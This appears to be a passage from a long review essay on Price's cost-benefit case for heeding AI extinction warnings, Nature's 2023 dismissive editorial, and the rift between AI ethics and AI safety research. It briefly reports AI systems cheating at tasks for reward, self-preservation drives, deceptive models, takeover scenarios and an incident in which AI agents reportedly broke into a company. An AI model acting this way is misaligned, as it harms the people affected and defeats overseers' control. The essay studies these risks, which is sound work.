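Price states his rule only in words, but cost-benefit arithmetic makes it more precise. Let p be the probability of a disaster, L the loss if it happens, and c the cost of a precaution that would prevent it. Without the precaution, the expected loss is pL. The precaution is worth taking if c is less than pL, or equivalently, if p is greater than c/L.

Suppose a precaution does harm equivalent to 1,000 deaths. It is worth taking against a disaster that would kill 10,000 people only if the chance of that disaster is more than one in ten. If the disaster would kill all eight billion people alive, any chance above one in eight million is enough. The required probability is lower because the possible loss is larger while the harm from the precaution is the same.

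This assumes that the precaution removes the danger completely, which a public warning would not. If the precaution removes only a fraction r of the danger, p must be greater than c/(rL). The table gives four invented cases, with L set at eight billion lives.

| Cost of the precaution, in lives | Share of the danger it removes | Precaution worthwhile if the chance is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | All | 1 in 8 million |
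| 1,000 | One-thousandth | 1 in 8,000 |
| 1,000,000 | All | 1 in 8,000 |
| 1,000,000 | One-thousandth | 1 in 8 |

In the last case, a person could put the chance of extinction at one in ten and still agree with the editors that the warnings were not worth the distraction. It is implausible that a distraction researchers have struggled to detect does as much harm as a million deaths, and anyone who counts the people who would never be born would set L much higher. But whether the warnings are worthwhile also depends on how much good they do, which Price does not estimate.

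In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent proposed much stricter limits than Price's airline standard. He accepted that avoiding a risk has drawbacks, and that under some cost-benefit analyses even his limit, far below one in a million billion per year, might be too strict. But he added that no such analysis could show that the risk was negligible. By the same reasoning, Nature's editors could consistently have argued that public warnings did more harm than good. But the editorial's last lines contrasted existential risks with "actual risks", and an argument about the harm done by warnings cannot support that contrast.

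### Missing probabilities

Price considers the objection that the shuttle engineers had objective grounds for their probabilities, while nobody has any for AI. He replies that the difference is one of degree, because NASA had no large statistical trials to draw on either. Risk managers often have to rely on imprecise and disputed expert estimates. Doing nothing does not avoid this problem, since it is also a choice with consequences.

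The first part of his reply understates what NASA knew. Feynman describes a safety officer's study of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, which found that 121 had failed, or about one in 25. Feynman thought one in 50 was a more reasonable figure for mature rockets, and that special care might bring it below one in 100. NASA officials objected that those rockets had carried no crew. The engineers' estimate was therefore in line with a long record of failures. No such record exists for extinction by AI, and none could, because no one would survive to compile it.

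Arvind Narayanan and his *AI Snake Oil* co-author Sayash Kapoor press this objection much harder in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They regard the published estimates as speculation presented as measurement. They grant that concrete evidence may come too late, but reply that governments have to set priorities and do not worry much about alien invasions either.

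This is a good reason not to base a law on a figure such as 10 per cent, but a weaker reason to dismiss the danger, because if nobody can estimate the probability, nobody can show that it is low enough to ignore. Price would probably add that, unlike with AI, leading scientists in the relevant field are not warning of an alien invasion.

*Probing the Improbable* (2008), by Ord and two colleagues, examines a problem with confident reassurance. An estimate that a disaster is extremely unlikely depends on a theory, a model and a calculation, any of which may be wrong. Suppose an expert puts the chance at one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that the reasoning is flawed, in which case the chance of disaster is one in 100. The overall chance is then about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the expert's figure. One remedy they propose is to have one team assess the risk while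 another plays devil's advocate, with each criticising the other in turn, and *Nature* was well placed to commission such an exchange.

### Pascal's mugging

The other objection Price considers is called Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment by Nick Bostrom. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon promises to return tomorrow with a huge reward if his victim hands over a wallet today. The victim does not believe him, but the mugger can keep raising the reward until even a minuscule chance of it seems worth more than the wallet. In the formula, L grows without limit, so c/L eventually drops below any probability the victim might assign. A rule like Price's might then forbid almost anything, if somebody could describe a big enough disaster. Price imagines the NASA official asking whether the engineers ever want to launch.

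He considers the objection reasonable. His practical answer is to look at the expertise of the people giving the warning, which would exclude the mugger. He also argues that the objection does not currently apply to AI, because the probabilities people claim are "very far from tiny".

For those probabilities, Price cites a 2021 survey by Rob Bensinger. According to *Predict responses to the "existential risk from AI" survey*, Bensinger sent it to about 117 people working on long-term AI issues, and 44 replied. Their median answers to its two questions were 20 and 30 per cent. The respondents are a poor sample for estimating these probabilities, since people often choose such work because they already fear the outcome.

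A much larger survey in 2023 produced lower figures. AI Impacts' *FAQ* states that thousands of researchers answered some version of its questions about extinction, with medians of 5 or 10 per cent. The wording may have raised the answers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a leading association of AI researchers, declined to take part because he thought many of the questions assumed a doomer's point of view. But 5 per cent is 500,000 times the risk allowed by Price's airline standard. His reply therefore holds even if the surveys are heavily biased, though it does assume that researchers' opinions are informative.

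### The same rule applied to cold fusion

Price has since used the rule against *Nature* in a case where the scientific consensus supported the editors. In 1989 the electrochemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had produced nuclear fusion on a tabletop. Most laboratories that tried to reproduce the result failed, and within months the prevailing view was strongly negative. One of *Nature*'s editors wondered in print whether "unrestrained mockery" would have put an end to the subject sooner. In *Gatekeeping*, Messinger, Metzler and Price (2026) argue that the editors never considered what would be lost if they wrongly dismissed a possible source of cheap, clean energy.

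Some readers will object that this sets the bar too low, because the inventor of a perpetual motion machine could also promise limitless energy. Some of the three writers also work in the field, which gives them a reason to want a low bar. But they wanted the journal only to insist on careful experiments and warn against hasty dismissal, which would have cost almost nothing. A call for billions of dollars in research funding would need a much higher probability of success.

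Messinger and colleagues also argue that ridicule makes a mistake hard to correct, because scientists stop listening to anyone connected with the subject. If the editors had made extinction by AI a disreputable topic, scientists might have been reluctant to consider later evidence. That danger was smaller in 2023 than in 1989, because Hinton and Bengio were among the most honoured people in their field and prime ministers were taking their warnings seriously.

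### In defence of the editors

Precaution can also harm people. If officials neglect a family wrongly accused of fraud because they are focused on the risk of extinction, that family's suffering is part of c. The family's loss is also certain, while extinction is only possible, and many people think a government owes more to those it is already harming. Douglas's duty to consider the consequences of error therefore applies to people who raise the alarm as well as those who dismiss it. But where researchers have looked, they have found little evidence that concern about extinction draws attention away from present harms, which is a problem for the editors' argument.

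The editors' claim that doomsday talk drives nations to compete over AI could be a stronger argument. If they were right, the warnings might make a catastrophe more likely, and r would be negative. No value of L could then justify the warnings, and a larger L would strengthen the case against them. Kent made a similar point about precaution in general, noting that people can also imagine unlikely disasters other than the one they are trying to prevent. Price does not address this possibility, and he cut the words about nations from his quotation. But the editors would have needed much stronger evidence for their claim to outweigh a danger this large.

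A defender could also reply that criticising a public narrative is different from ignoring a risk. An emergency doctor can test everyone with chest pain without telling the whole waiting room that they may be dying. Price's examples are about decisions on the danger itself, such as whether to launch a shuttle or send a patient home, but the editors were not deciding whether to release an AI system. They also recommended a precaution, which was to have better-qualified ethics boards.

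This defence is convincing for some of the editorial but not for the headline's instruction to stop talking. Boisjoly could warn his managers privately because they had the power to stop the launch. In 2023 nobody had comparable power over AI, and governments were unlikely to create it for a danger that nobody discussed in public.

### From a plea to a principle

In 2023 Price and Connelly accused *Nature* of "a serious failure of judgement". They ended by calling its dismissal of the risks irresponsible and writing, "We urge Nature to reconsider." Price's 2024 paper does not repeat that appeal. He still calls the dismissal "little short of reckless", but he stresses that *Nature* was not uniquely at fault and suggests, as the most charitable explanation, that the editors overlooked the principle altogether. He wants his title to become as familiar a slogan as "correlation is not causation",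 so that scientists and journalists will notice when they violate the principle. He also asks national academies and respected journals to remind all sides of it in future debates about new technologies.

Price also became more careful about the distraction argument. In the earlier paper, he and Connelly called it absurd to assume that people cannot worry about two things at once, and compared this to having to stop walking to chew gum. They illustrated how immediate and long-term risks are connected by arguing that if addictive algorithms are worsening mental health, people will find it harder to deal with every other threat. By 2024 Price acknowledged that time and money are limited and that somebody has to choose. He thought this was a reason to study both kinds of risk together, since too much specialisation would be inefficient. That is a better answer than the chewing-gum comparison,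 but a joint programme would still have to divide its budget.

*Nature* eventually printed a letter from the two men, which had appeared by early October 2023. Price says it grew out of their paper from that year. Its title, "AI governance must deal with long-term risks as well", is much milder than the paper's accusation, and the words "as well" allow for the editors' concern about present harms. Printing the letter did not mean that the editors agreed with it, and they do not appear to have published a reply, so evidence of any change of mind would have to come from the journal's later articles.

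## The editorial's place in the dispute between AI ethics and AI safety

Price and Connelly wrote to *Nature* about "long-term risks", a label that researchers had been arguing over for years. The underlying dispute also predated the editorial. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) quotes the scholar Kate Crawford, who in 2016 called worries about advanced AI "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". In November 2022 Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing expert who had just begun a year's work on safety at OpenAI, told an audience that the AI ethics and AI safety communities "despise each other". A few months earlier he had thought the two terms meant more or less the same thing. Häggström, who repeats Aaronson's remark, considers it exaggerated but truer than one might wish.

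### What the two communities disagree about

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI safety back to Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's writing on superintelligence. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) turned their worries into engineering questions, such as how to stop a system from earning its reward by cheating. AI ethics draws more on critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science. When a system causes harm, a safety researcher tends to suspect that its designers gave it the wrong goal, while an ethics researcher looks at the institutions behind it and the inequalities in its data. Brauner and Chan's example of the American health system fits both descriptions, because a badly chosen measure reproduced an existing injustice.

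AI researchers disagree with one another, as well as with ethicists, about how likely AI is to cause human extinction. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning and found two clusters of opinion. One group saw future AI as a tool that people could switch off if it misbehaved. The other expected it to behave like an agent and develop a drive to preserve itself. The first group knew less about AI safety research. Of all respondents, 63 per cent knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to protect themselves and acquire resources.

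Field infers that safety researchers should explain their concepts better. But people who find a danger far-fetched have little reason to read about it, so their scepticism could just as easily be the cause of their ignorance. Only about a tenth of the people Field invited took part, and the survey did not target ethicists. Of those who responded, 43 per cent agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated, yet 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements, a position that neither *Nature*'s headline nor the extinction statement represents.

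The communities also have different standards of evidence. Stix and Maas (2021) suggest in *Bridging the Gap* that researchers disagree about how probable a danger must be to justify action, and about what could show that it is probable. If a current system cheats at its task, a safety researcher may see a small demonstration of how a more powerful one could escape control, while a sceptic sees a fault in one piece of software and thinks the extrapolation unwarranted. An auditor can count the women a hiring program rejected, but nobody can make a comparable measurement of a system that does not exist yet. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the tension between working on the most certain problems and working on the most extreme ones may be a central cause of the split.

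Each community doubts the other's authority too. Critics of AI safety point to the influence of effective altruism on the field and to the company executives who endorse its warnings. Engineers object that ethicists who call for justice or inclusion seldom tell a programmer what to change, an objection Roytburg and Miller call the scoping argument. The two sides value different expertise, such as knowing how a model works or knowing what happens to claimants when a welfare office starts using it. Amba Kak's remark about who counts as an expert, which the editors quoted, belongs to this part of the dispute.

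Finally, the two camps worry about different victims. Extinction would kill everyone, whereas biased systems mostly harm people who already have little power. Roytburg and Miller use the phrase "deferred justice" for the fear that marginalised people will have to wait for fair treatment while researchers deal with a speculative danger to everyone. Häggström suspects that a habit of looking for privileged and marginalised groups makes it hard for some ethicists to take seriously a disaster that would affect everyone equally. But a catastrophe short of extinction would not affect everyone equally. One that killed a tenth of humanity would probably be worst in poor countries, so someone who cares most about the worst-off also has reason to worry about extreme risk.

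### Where the editors stood

The editors were closer to AI ethics on each of these questions. They contrasted existential risks with "actual risks", objected to the dominance of executives and technologists, and wanted places at the British summit for people AI had harmed.

The editorial also used language familiar from the dispute. Gebru and her co-authors on "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about large language models, had published a response to the pause letter of March 2023. Techdirt's *It's Good That AI Tech Bros Are Thinking About What Could Go* reproduces part of it. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They blamed longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future, for ignoring "the actual harms" of systems already in use. They also said the letter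 addressed none of those harms, which was a little unfair, since its signatories had asked about propaganda and jobs. Three months later, *Nature*'s editors used both "fearmongering" and "actual risks" in their closing lines. The words are too common to prove that the editors borrowed them, but a reader who had followed the dispute would have recognised which side they came from.

The argument was also familiar. Sasha Luccioni, then a researcher at Hugging Face, had called the pause letter "misdirection", a conjuror's term like the editors' "sleight of hand". On 15 May, six weeks before the editorial appeared, the Oxford academics Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023) made its central claim in *No need to wait for the future*, writing that "dwelling on imagined future catastrophes diverts attention from real ethical dangers". They also denied that AI was on a path to surpassing human intelligence,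 if that was possible at all, a premise missing from the quoted parts of the editorial. They did not defend this premise, though their advice follows easily from it. Meredith Whittaker, who had led the AI Now Institute's 2018 report, was blunter, and Häggström quotes her dismissing existential risk from AI as "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story".

In 2023 Narayanan made a more careful case than the editorial did, because he objected to how people used long-term concerns without denying that the concerns were legitimate. Price would have had much less to criticise if the editors had done the same. Narayanan called some of the pause letter's questions "ridiculous", but he also wrote that they raised "valid long-term concerns" which people had "repeatedly strategically deployed to divert attention from present harms". He feared that hype would lead companies to lock their models down, making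 it harder for outsiders to address security risks. He later gave up the distraction claim.

### Calls for the other side to be quiet

Häggström gives *Nature*'s headline as one example of a pattern in which the AI ethics side tells the AI safety side to stop talking. He had planned to describe two communities that accused each other equally of taking attention from the important problems, but after looking at what they had written, he concluded that calls for the other side to withdraw "come overwhelmingly from the AI ethics camp". In his experience, safety researchers object to ethicists telling them to stop talking, but hardly ever to ethicists' work.

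The closest equivalents he found on the safety side were an occasional snide remark by Yudkowsky and Hinton's statement that the possibility of smarter machines replacing humanity was a more serious threat than bias, "even though bias and discrimination are happening now and need to be confronted urgently". Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, recalls a less gracious remark from a 2023 interview, in which Hinton dismissed Gebru's concerns as not "existentially serious", though he wasn't asking her to stop raising them.

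Häggström places himself mostly in AI safety, so he is more likely to notice a demand that he be quiet than a slight against somebody else. The safety researchers he talks to may not be typical, and he relied on his impression of the literature rather than a count.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 papers on AI safety. An AI model scored each paper on how seriously it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the concerns of both. By these scores, 26 ethics papers (1.48 per cent) and six safety papers (0.34 per cent) rejected the other field's framing outright. This agrees with Häggström's claim that the ethics side is more hostile, but the counts are small, and a researcher can reject a field's ideas without wanting its members to stop talking.

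The scores are uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers by hand, and their scores agreed only moderately with the model's until they read its explanations and revised some of their own. Their sample included only 100 of the more than 3,000 papers that the model had classed as disengaged, so they may have missed some hostile ones.

Disengagement was by far the most common result, at 95.4 per cent. Three-quarters of the ethics papers and 60 per cent of the safety papers never mentioned the other field. Most researchers work on their own problems, and the quarrel goes on mainly in interviews, social media posts and opinion pieces. The editorial therefore matters more to the dispute than its length suggests, because few opinion pages influence scientists as much as *Nature*'s.

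An ethicist could accept that the calls for silence are one-sided and explain them by a difference in power, since people whose warnings have already reached the prime minister don't need to ask anyone else to be quiet. Émile Torres, an AI ethicist who has written with Gebru, gives another reason for hostility to AI safety, according to Häggström's account of a podcast. Torres argues that AI safety has the same roots as accelerationism, the movement to develop AI as fast as possible, and that safety researchers who now want a slowdown will therefore rejoin the race once they think they can control the result. Torres also regards superintelligence as an inherently Western and colonial project, and so expects nothing good from it. If Torres is right, ethicists have reason to oppose AI safety even if it takes no attention from their own work.

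Häggström once found this alliance between safety and accelerationism absurd. He now concedes there are some signs of it, because the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the extinction statement and then kept racing to develop AI. In September 2026 the same three men supported a slower pace, which counts against Torres's prediction, though their companies have given up little so far. Häggström also accuses Gebru and Torres of quoting Hinton's comparison without its last 14 words, which are about confronting bias urgently.

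He is less persuasive when he turns to psychology. He thinks ethicists rarely give good reasons for dismissing existential risk, so he looks for other causes of their scepticism, such as a habit of opening talks with a joke about the Terminator films. He admits this is speculation. A critic could likewise attribute his beliefs to his background in longtermism, and neither explanation would show who was right about the danger.

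### "Near-term" and "long-term"

Prunkl and Whittlestone found that people use the labels "near-term" and "long-term" for four different contrasts: current AI versus much more advanced AI, effects that come soon versus far in the future, well-understood problems versus speculative ones, and limited harms versus enormous ones. All four are matters of degree, and an issue can be near-term in one respect and long-term in another. For example, an algorithm already in use might entrench an injustice for generations.

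Prunkl and Whittlestone illustrate the confusion this causes with an exchange from 2016. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni disputed Bostrom's claim that superhuman AI could threaten humanity, citing a survey of experts who did not expect such AI soon. Two of Bostrom's defenders replied that his argument never assumed it would come soon. *Nature*'s headline encourages the same misunderstanding by contrasting "tomorrow's" doomsday with risks "today".

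Häggström wants to abandon the term "long-term" because forecasts have shortened so much. In 2020 the most respected forecast gave a median of three decades until AI transformed the world. By 2024 many estimates were below ten years, and he finds it confusing to call something "long-term" when leading experts expect it this decade. Even people trying to end the quarrel have found the labels hard to drop. Sætra and Danaher called their 2023 paper "Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks". Price and Connelly also gave the editors an unnecessary advantage by writing about "long-term risks" in their letter. Hinton's estimate at the time was five to 20 years, which put the danger within most readers' lifetimes.

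The table applies Prunkl and Whittlestone's four contrasts to some cases. The judgements are rough, and the last column gives the worst plausible outcome.

| Case | AI it requires | When the effects come | How well understood | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring software | Current | Now, perhaps for generations | Well documented | Lasting inequality |
| Autonomous weapons | Current or slightly better | Now, and later if they help to start a war | Weapons well, their effect on war poorly | War between nuclear powers |
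| AI-assisted surveillance | Current | Now, perhaps permanently | Use well, permanence poorly | A dystopia that nobody can overthrow |
| Rogue superintelligence | Far more advanced | Unknown | Speculative | Extinction |

The two middle rows do not fit either label. Prunkl and Whittlestone found that autonomous weapons are a common example of a near-term issue. But Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, worry that an AI arms race could pressure states to invest in such weapons and could make fighting between powerful states more likely. *Nature*'s editors expressed much the same fear, so the usual division between the two camps does not hold on this subject.

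Surveillance has mostly been a subject for AI ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found facial recognition among the topics that distinguish ethics papers from safety papers. But Ord's definition of existential risk includes an unrecoverable dystopia, and a government that could watch all its citizens might become impossible to remove. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen say AI surveillance greatly increases what states know about individuals and the power states have over them. A campaigner against police cameras and a philosopher who fears permanent tyranny could therefore want the same law, though the philosopher would worry much less about cameras in a country where voters can still change the government.

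Luccioni was working at Hugging Face when she complained of attention to "hypothetical powers and harms". In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the company, and a kind of event that safety researchers had long warned about became a present harm.

### Proposals for reconciliation

In 2019 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote about "bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI" in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a sister journal of *Nature*. As Prunkl and Whittlestone quote them, they saw "two seemingly separate communities of researchers and technologists", but they stressed the grey areas and continuities between the two kinds of concern. Their approach would change how researchers see the boundary. A year later, Prunkl and Whittlestone asked researchers to say whether they meant advanced technology or distant effects, and to state the assumptions behind their priorities. Such clarity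 would prevent arguments like Etzioni's with Bostrom, but people who understood each other could still disagree about which problem to fund.

Stix and Maas addressed that remaining disagreement with an idea from constitutional law, the "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. Such an agreement suits cases in which the underlying dispute is unlikely to end soon and a shared practical problem is urgent. Their main precedent was the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments adopted without agreeing on a philosophy of rights. A similar agreement on AI would let ethicists and safety researchers back the independent audits that Brauner and Chan wanted, without either group having to persuade the other.

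Stix and Maas supported the proposal with cases from other technologies. In the early 2000s, two leading figures in nanotechnology quarrelled publicly. The dispute reduced the field to a caricature, and in their view its members missed a chance to interest politicians in developing it responsibly. Scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s kept to a few concrete goals and helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting them. Three or four chosen examples cannot show that unity usually works, and the missile scientists had the simpler task of opposing one kind of weapon. Stix and Maas also warned that policymakers might treat a divided community as a set of interest groups, and that political moods could shift and make progress much harder. The mood had shifted by the 2025 Paris summit, though probably not because of quarrels among researchers.

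The agreement also depends on the two sides wanting the same measures. They could agree on a law about audits but not on one about the open release of powerful models. Many ethicists value open release as a check on monopoly, while many safety researchers fear it would make misuse easier.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argued that AI already in use may be an existential risk factor, Ord's term for a condition that makes a catastrophe more likely or harder to deal with but would not itself destroy humanity's prospects. The standard example is a war between great powers, which could push them to develop or use weapons of mass destruction. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen pointed to AI's effects on the balance of power and on the information people rely on. If AI is such a factor, they argued, researchers on existential risk should study disinformation and surveillance now, without waiting for a superintelligence.

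Kasirzadeh goes further and argues that accumulated present harms could themselves lead to catastrophe. She lists *Nature*'s editorial among the popular writing that treats existential and present risks as separate. In her view, most discussion of existential risk assumes a "decisive" event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. Her "accumulative" hypothesis is that many smaller disruptions could weaken society until an ordinary shock caused an irreversible collapse. In her main scenario, years of manipulation, fake media and economic disruption leave people distrustful and institutions fragile. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, disinformation hinders the response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

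Kasirzadeh recommends combining two kinds of governance, one for each route. To prevent a decisive catastrophe, she proposes central control similar to the rules against nuclear proliferation, with international monitoring of advanced AI. To prevent an accumulative one, she wants many bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, as financial regulators do when they look for risks to the whole banking system.

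She considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without anything like human extinction. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a disruption can spread but not that it could be permanent, since most economies recovered within a few years. The wars in her scenario would probably do much of the irreversible damage, so the scenario's likelihood depends heavily on whether AI makes large wars more likely. She may be right that the accumulative route is no less plausible than the decisive one, but that gives a reader who finds both improbable little reason to worry about either.

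Some ethicists may also object to this way of reconciling the two sides. If present harms matter because they could add up to a catastrophe, that gives no reason to attend to harms that never will. A family wrongly accused of fraud deserves help whether or not its misfortune weakens civilisation. Kasirzadeh does not deny this, but a funder who adopted her framework and cared only about existential risk could pass over that family.

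Häggström proposes a political alliance between AI ethicists and safety researchers. He sees them as natural allies against the accelerationists, among whom he counts Tyler Cowen, because both groups want AI companies to proceed with caution. He admits that people also form other alliances. In a public debate on 22 June 2023, a few days before the editorial appeared, Melanie Mitchell, whom he describes as an AI ethicist, joined Yann LeCun in arguing that AI poses no existential risk, against Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark. Häggström's alliance would be easier to hold together while governments are considering whether to restrain AI companies than after they have agreed to do so and must choose what to restrain.

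### Links between the two literatures

Roytburg and Miller studied 6,442 papers on AI ethics or AI safety from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations joined two authors from the same camp. The two camps are of similar size, so random pairing would give about 50 per cent.

The gap is real, but the figure probably exaggerates it. Just over half the authors in Roytburg and Miller's network, which includes only people with at least two papers, had used key terms from both fields and belonged to neither camp. The published percentages are consistent with each other if Roytburg and Miller left these authors out of the calculation or assigned each of them to a side, and either choice makes the division look cleaner than it is. They also stress that few people connect the camps, because the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the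 shortest paths between the two. But when they shuffled the labels at random, the same authors still lay on 53 per cent. Most of the dependence on these authors therefore arises because a few prolific people link others whatever their subject.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined the content of papers and found many problems that AI ethics and AI safety already share, including poor benchmarks, secrecy about training data and weak governance. Only 59 papers engaged closely with the other field and combined its concerns with their own, and none dealt with making models robust against attack. This is a missed opportunity, because technical safeguards can conflict. One paper they cite reports that methods for reducing toxic language had made models more biased against marginalised groups. A safety team that measured only toxicity would have counted the change as a success, but an ethics researcher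 could have told the team to measure bias as well.

They also found broad agreement about competition. Among the papers that engaged seriously with both fields, those that discussed an AI race mostly accepted that it undermines safety precautions, and disagreed mainly about whether companies and states could make credible promises to cooperate. *Nature*'s editors raised a similar worry in their passage on rivalry between nations and the military arms race.

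## Whether Nature's coverage of extreme risk changed

Price and Connelly ended their 2023 rebuttal, published elsewhere, by urging *Nature* to reconsider. Over the next three years the journal published editorials on AI law, features on deceptive AI models and the doomsday debate, and experiments by AI safety researchers. The editors wrote only some of these pieces, so not all of them are equally good evidence that the editors changed their minds.

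### What would count as a change

Only *Nature*'s unsigned editorials give the journal's own view. Its reporters describe what other people think, so a feature quoting frightened researchers shows that some researchers are frightened and that an editor found this newsworthy. Book reviewers, letter writers and other outside contributors give their own opinions, and the editors may print an opinion they reject to air a disagreement. The editors publish a research paper when they and its reviewers consider the work sound and important. Publishing a paper on harmful behaviour in AI models therefore suggests that they take the subject seriously as science, but it doesn't commit them to a view about extinction.

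Other journals with *Nature* in their titles have their own editors, so their articles are not evidence of *Nature*'s position. Hoes and Gilardi cite one such article, a 2024 piece in *Nature Human Behaviour* by Gilardi, Kasirzadeh and three colleagues on the need to understand the effect of narratives about generative AI. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's earlier piece appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

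The clearest sign of change would be *Nature*'s editors admitting that the 2023 editorial was wrong, but journals seldom do this with opinions. A more realistic sign would be an editorial that describes extinction or loss of control over AI as a danger governments should act on, without adding that talk about it does harm. Mentioning the fear without disparaging the people who have it would be a weaker sign. If the editors again told people to stop discussing extinction, their position clearly would not have changed. Silence is hard to interpret because *Nature* usually publishes only one or two editorials a week across all of science.

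The amount of news coverage is also a poor guide to the editors' views. AI changed so much between 2023 and 2026 that reporters would have had more to write about its dangers in any case.

### The journal's record before 2023

Seven years before its 2023 editorial against AI doomsday talk, *Nature* defended people who worried about AI. In early 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, gave a mocking "Luddite award" to a loose group that included Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking. Symons recounts in *Artificial concerns?* that the think tank accused them of "feverish hand-wringing" about an AI apocalypse, and that *Nature* responded with a strident editorial defending "legitimate concerns".

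That editorial appeared on 26 April 2016. According to the excerpt in Ethical Psychology's *Anticipating artificial intelligence* (2016), the editors wrote that machines able to outperform people at everything might improve themselves beyond human control, and might have interests that conflicted with ours. They called this an "extreme scenario, which cannot be discounted". They also described more immediate risks, including mass surveillance, attacks on cities and industries over-reliant on AI, and weapons that decide for themselves whom to kill. Symons quotes another passage in which they feared permanent mass unemployment and inequality, especially along lines of class, race and gender.

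In 2016 the editors already thought the public was paying attention to the wrong part of the problem, writing that the extreme scenario "captures most popular attention". They used this to defend critics of AI, arguing that it was misleading to dismiss every concern as a fear of runaway machines. In 2023 the editors treated the same imbalance as a reason to stop discussing runaway machines at all. Their word "fearmongering" resembled the think tank's language, but they wanted more regulation, while the think tank presumably wants less, given that it hands out Luddite awards.

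Outside contributors had argued both sides in *Nature* by then. In *Robotics* (2015), four leading researchers described their concerns about intelligent machines and suggested ways to reduce the risks to society. The disagreement became sharper in October 2016, when the White House published a report on the future of AI. Crawford and Calo (2016) had helped to organise the four workshops behind that report. In *There is a blind spot in AI research*, they wrote that the workshops had exposed "a major blind spot", and they argued that fears about AI's future effects were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already in use. Hoes and Gilardi cite them for the worry that misguided fears may send resources in unproductive directions. The distraction argument had appeared in *Nature* more than six years before the editors made it themselves.

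Davies (2016) made the opposite case there the same month, in *Program good ethics into artificial intelligence*. He argued that a superintelligent AI, conscious or not, could improve itself and start changing the world according to its own values, and would then be difficult to control. He suggested funding a project to make sure that the first such system was friendly, "beating any malicious AI to the finish line". Davies thus went from fearing superintelligence to recommending that somebody build it first, a small example of the reasoning that worried *Nature*'s editors in 2023. However, he had in mind a team of ethics-minded researchers rather than competing nations.

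The 2023 editorial was therefore a reversal on one point. In 2016 the editors had written that nobody could discount the extreme scenario, and they now contrasted existential risks with "actual risks". Otherwise, they chose Crawford and Calo's position from those *Nature* had already published, and their concern about surveillance, weapons and inequality had hardly changed. The reversal was limited, since the 2016 concession took up a few words in an editorial that was mostly about other things. None of the passages that people have quoted from the 2023 editorial mention the earlier one, and the editors may not have noticed the contradiction.

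### Editorials and articles on regulation

Nature printed a separate letter from Price and Connelly in autumn 2023, then returned to AI policy on 11 January 2024 with an unsigned editorial, *There are holes in Europe's AI Act*. The editors wrote that the European Union had promised scientists a front-row seat in working out how to regulate AI, and that scientists should use it to fill some big gaps in the plans. This was much the same advice as in 2023, when the editors wanted more researchers and affected people at the British summit. Neither the editorial's headline nor the summary beneath it mentions extreme risk.

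In late 2025, Nature's news report *China wants to lead the world on AI regulation* covered China's proposal for a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization to coordinate regulation between countries. The report described the risks that governments had yet to deal with as ranging from inequality to existential catastrophe. It noted that supporters of a binding international agreement compare it to the arrangements for nuclear power and aviation, although such an agreement would face many obstacles.

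A week later, *Nature* published *China is leading the world on AI governance* (2025). It is almost certainly an editorial, because its writers refer to what *Nature* "reported last week" and tell governments around the world to "get on board" with the Chinese plan. They warn that AI could worsen inequality, help criminals and spread misinformation, and add, "Some prominent researchers even argue that superintelligent AI could one day destroy humanity."

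The word "even" distances the editors from the claim, and they did not say whether they believed it. But they also didn't call it fearmongering or suggest that the researchers were distracting anyone. They listed extinction last among the harms in an article urging governments to regulate AI together. In 2023 they had argued that doomsday talk weakens the case for regulation, but here they briefly used it to strengthen that case. This meets the weaker standard for a change but not the stronger one, because they did not recommend any measure specifically against extinction or loss of control.

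They still worried about competition but explained it differently. In the same article, they complained that American companies have to police themselves "while also being in relentless competition", and that the United States has no national rules on AI. They blamed commercial rivalry and the lack of a law rather than doomsday talk.

In an article on AI legislation, Nature (2026) cited figures from Stanford University's AI Index showing that countries passed at least 30 AI laws in 2023 and another 40 in 2024, and that American states passed 82 AI-related bills in 2024. There was little activity in poorer countries, while the US federal government was cancelling AI policy work and challenging the states' laws. Countries passed more AI laws in the year after the extinction warnings than in the year of the warnings, which counts against the claim that such warnings weaken regulation. But the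 comparison is crude, because ChatGPT would have prompted many of these laws anyway and the counts don't measure how strict the laws are.

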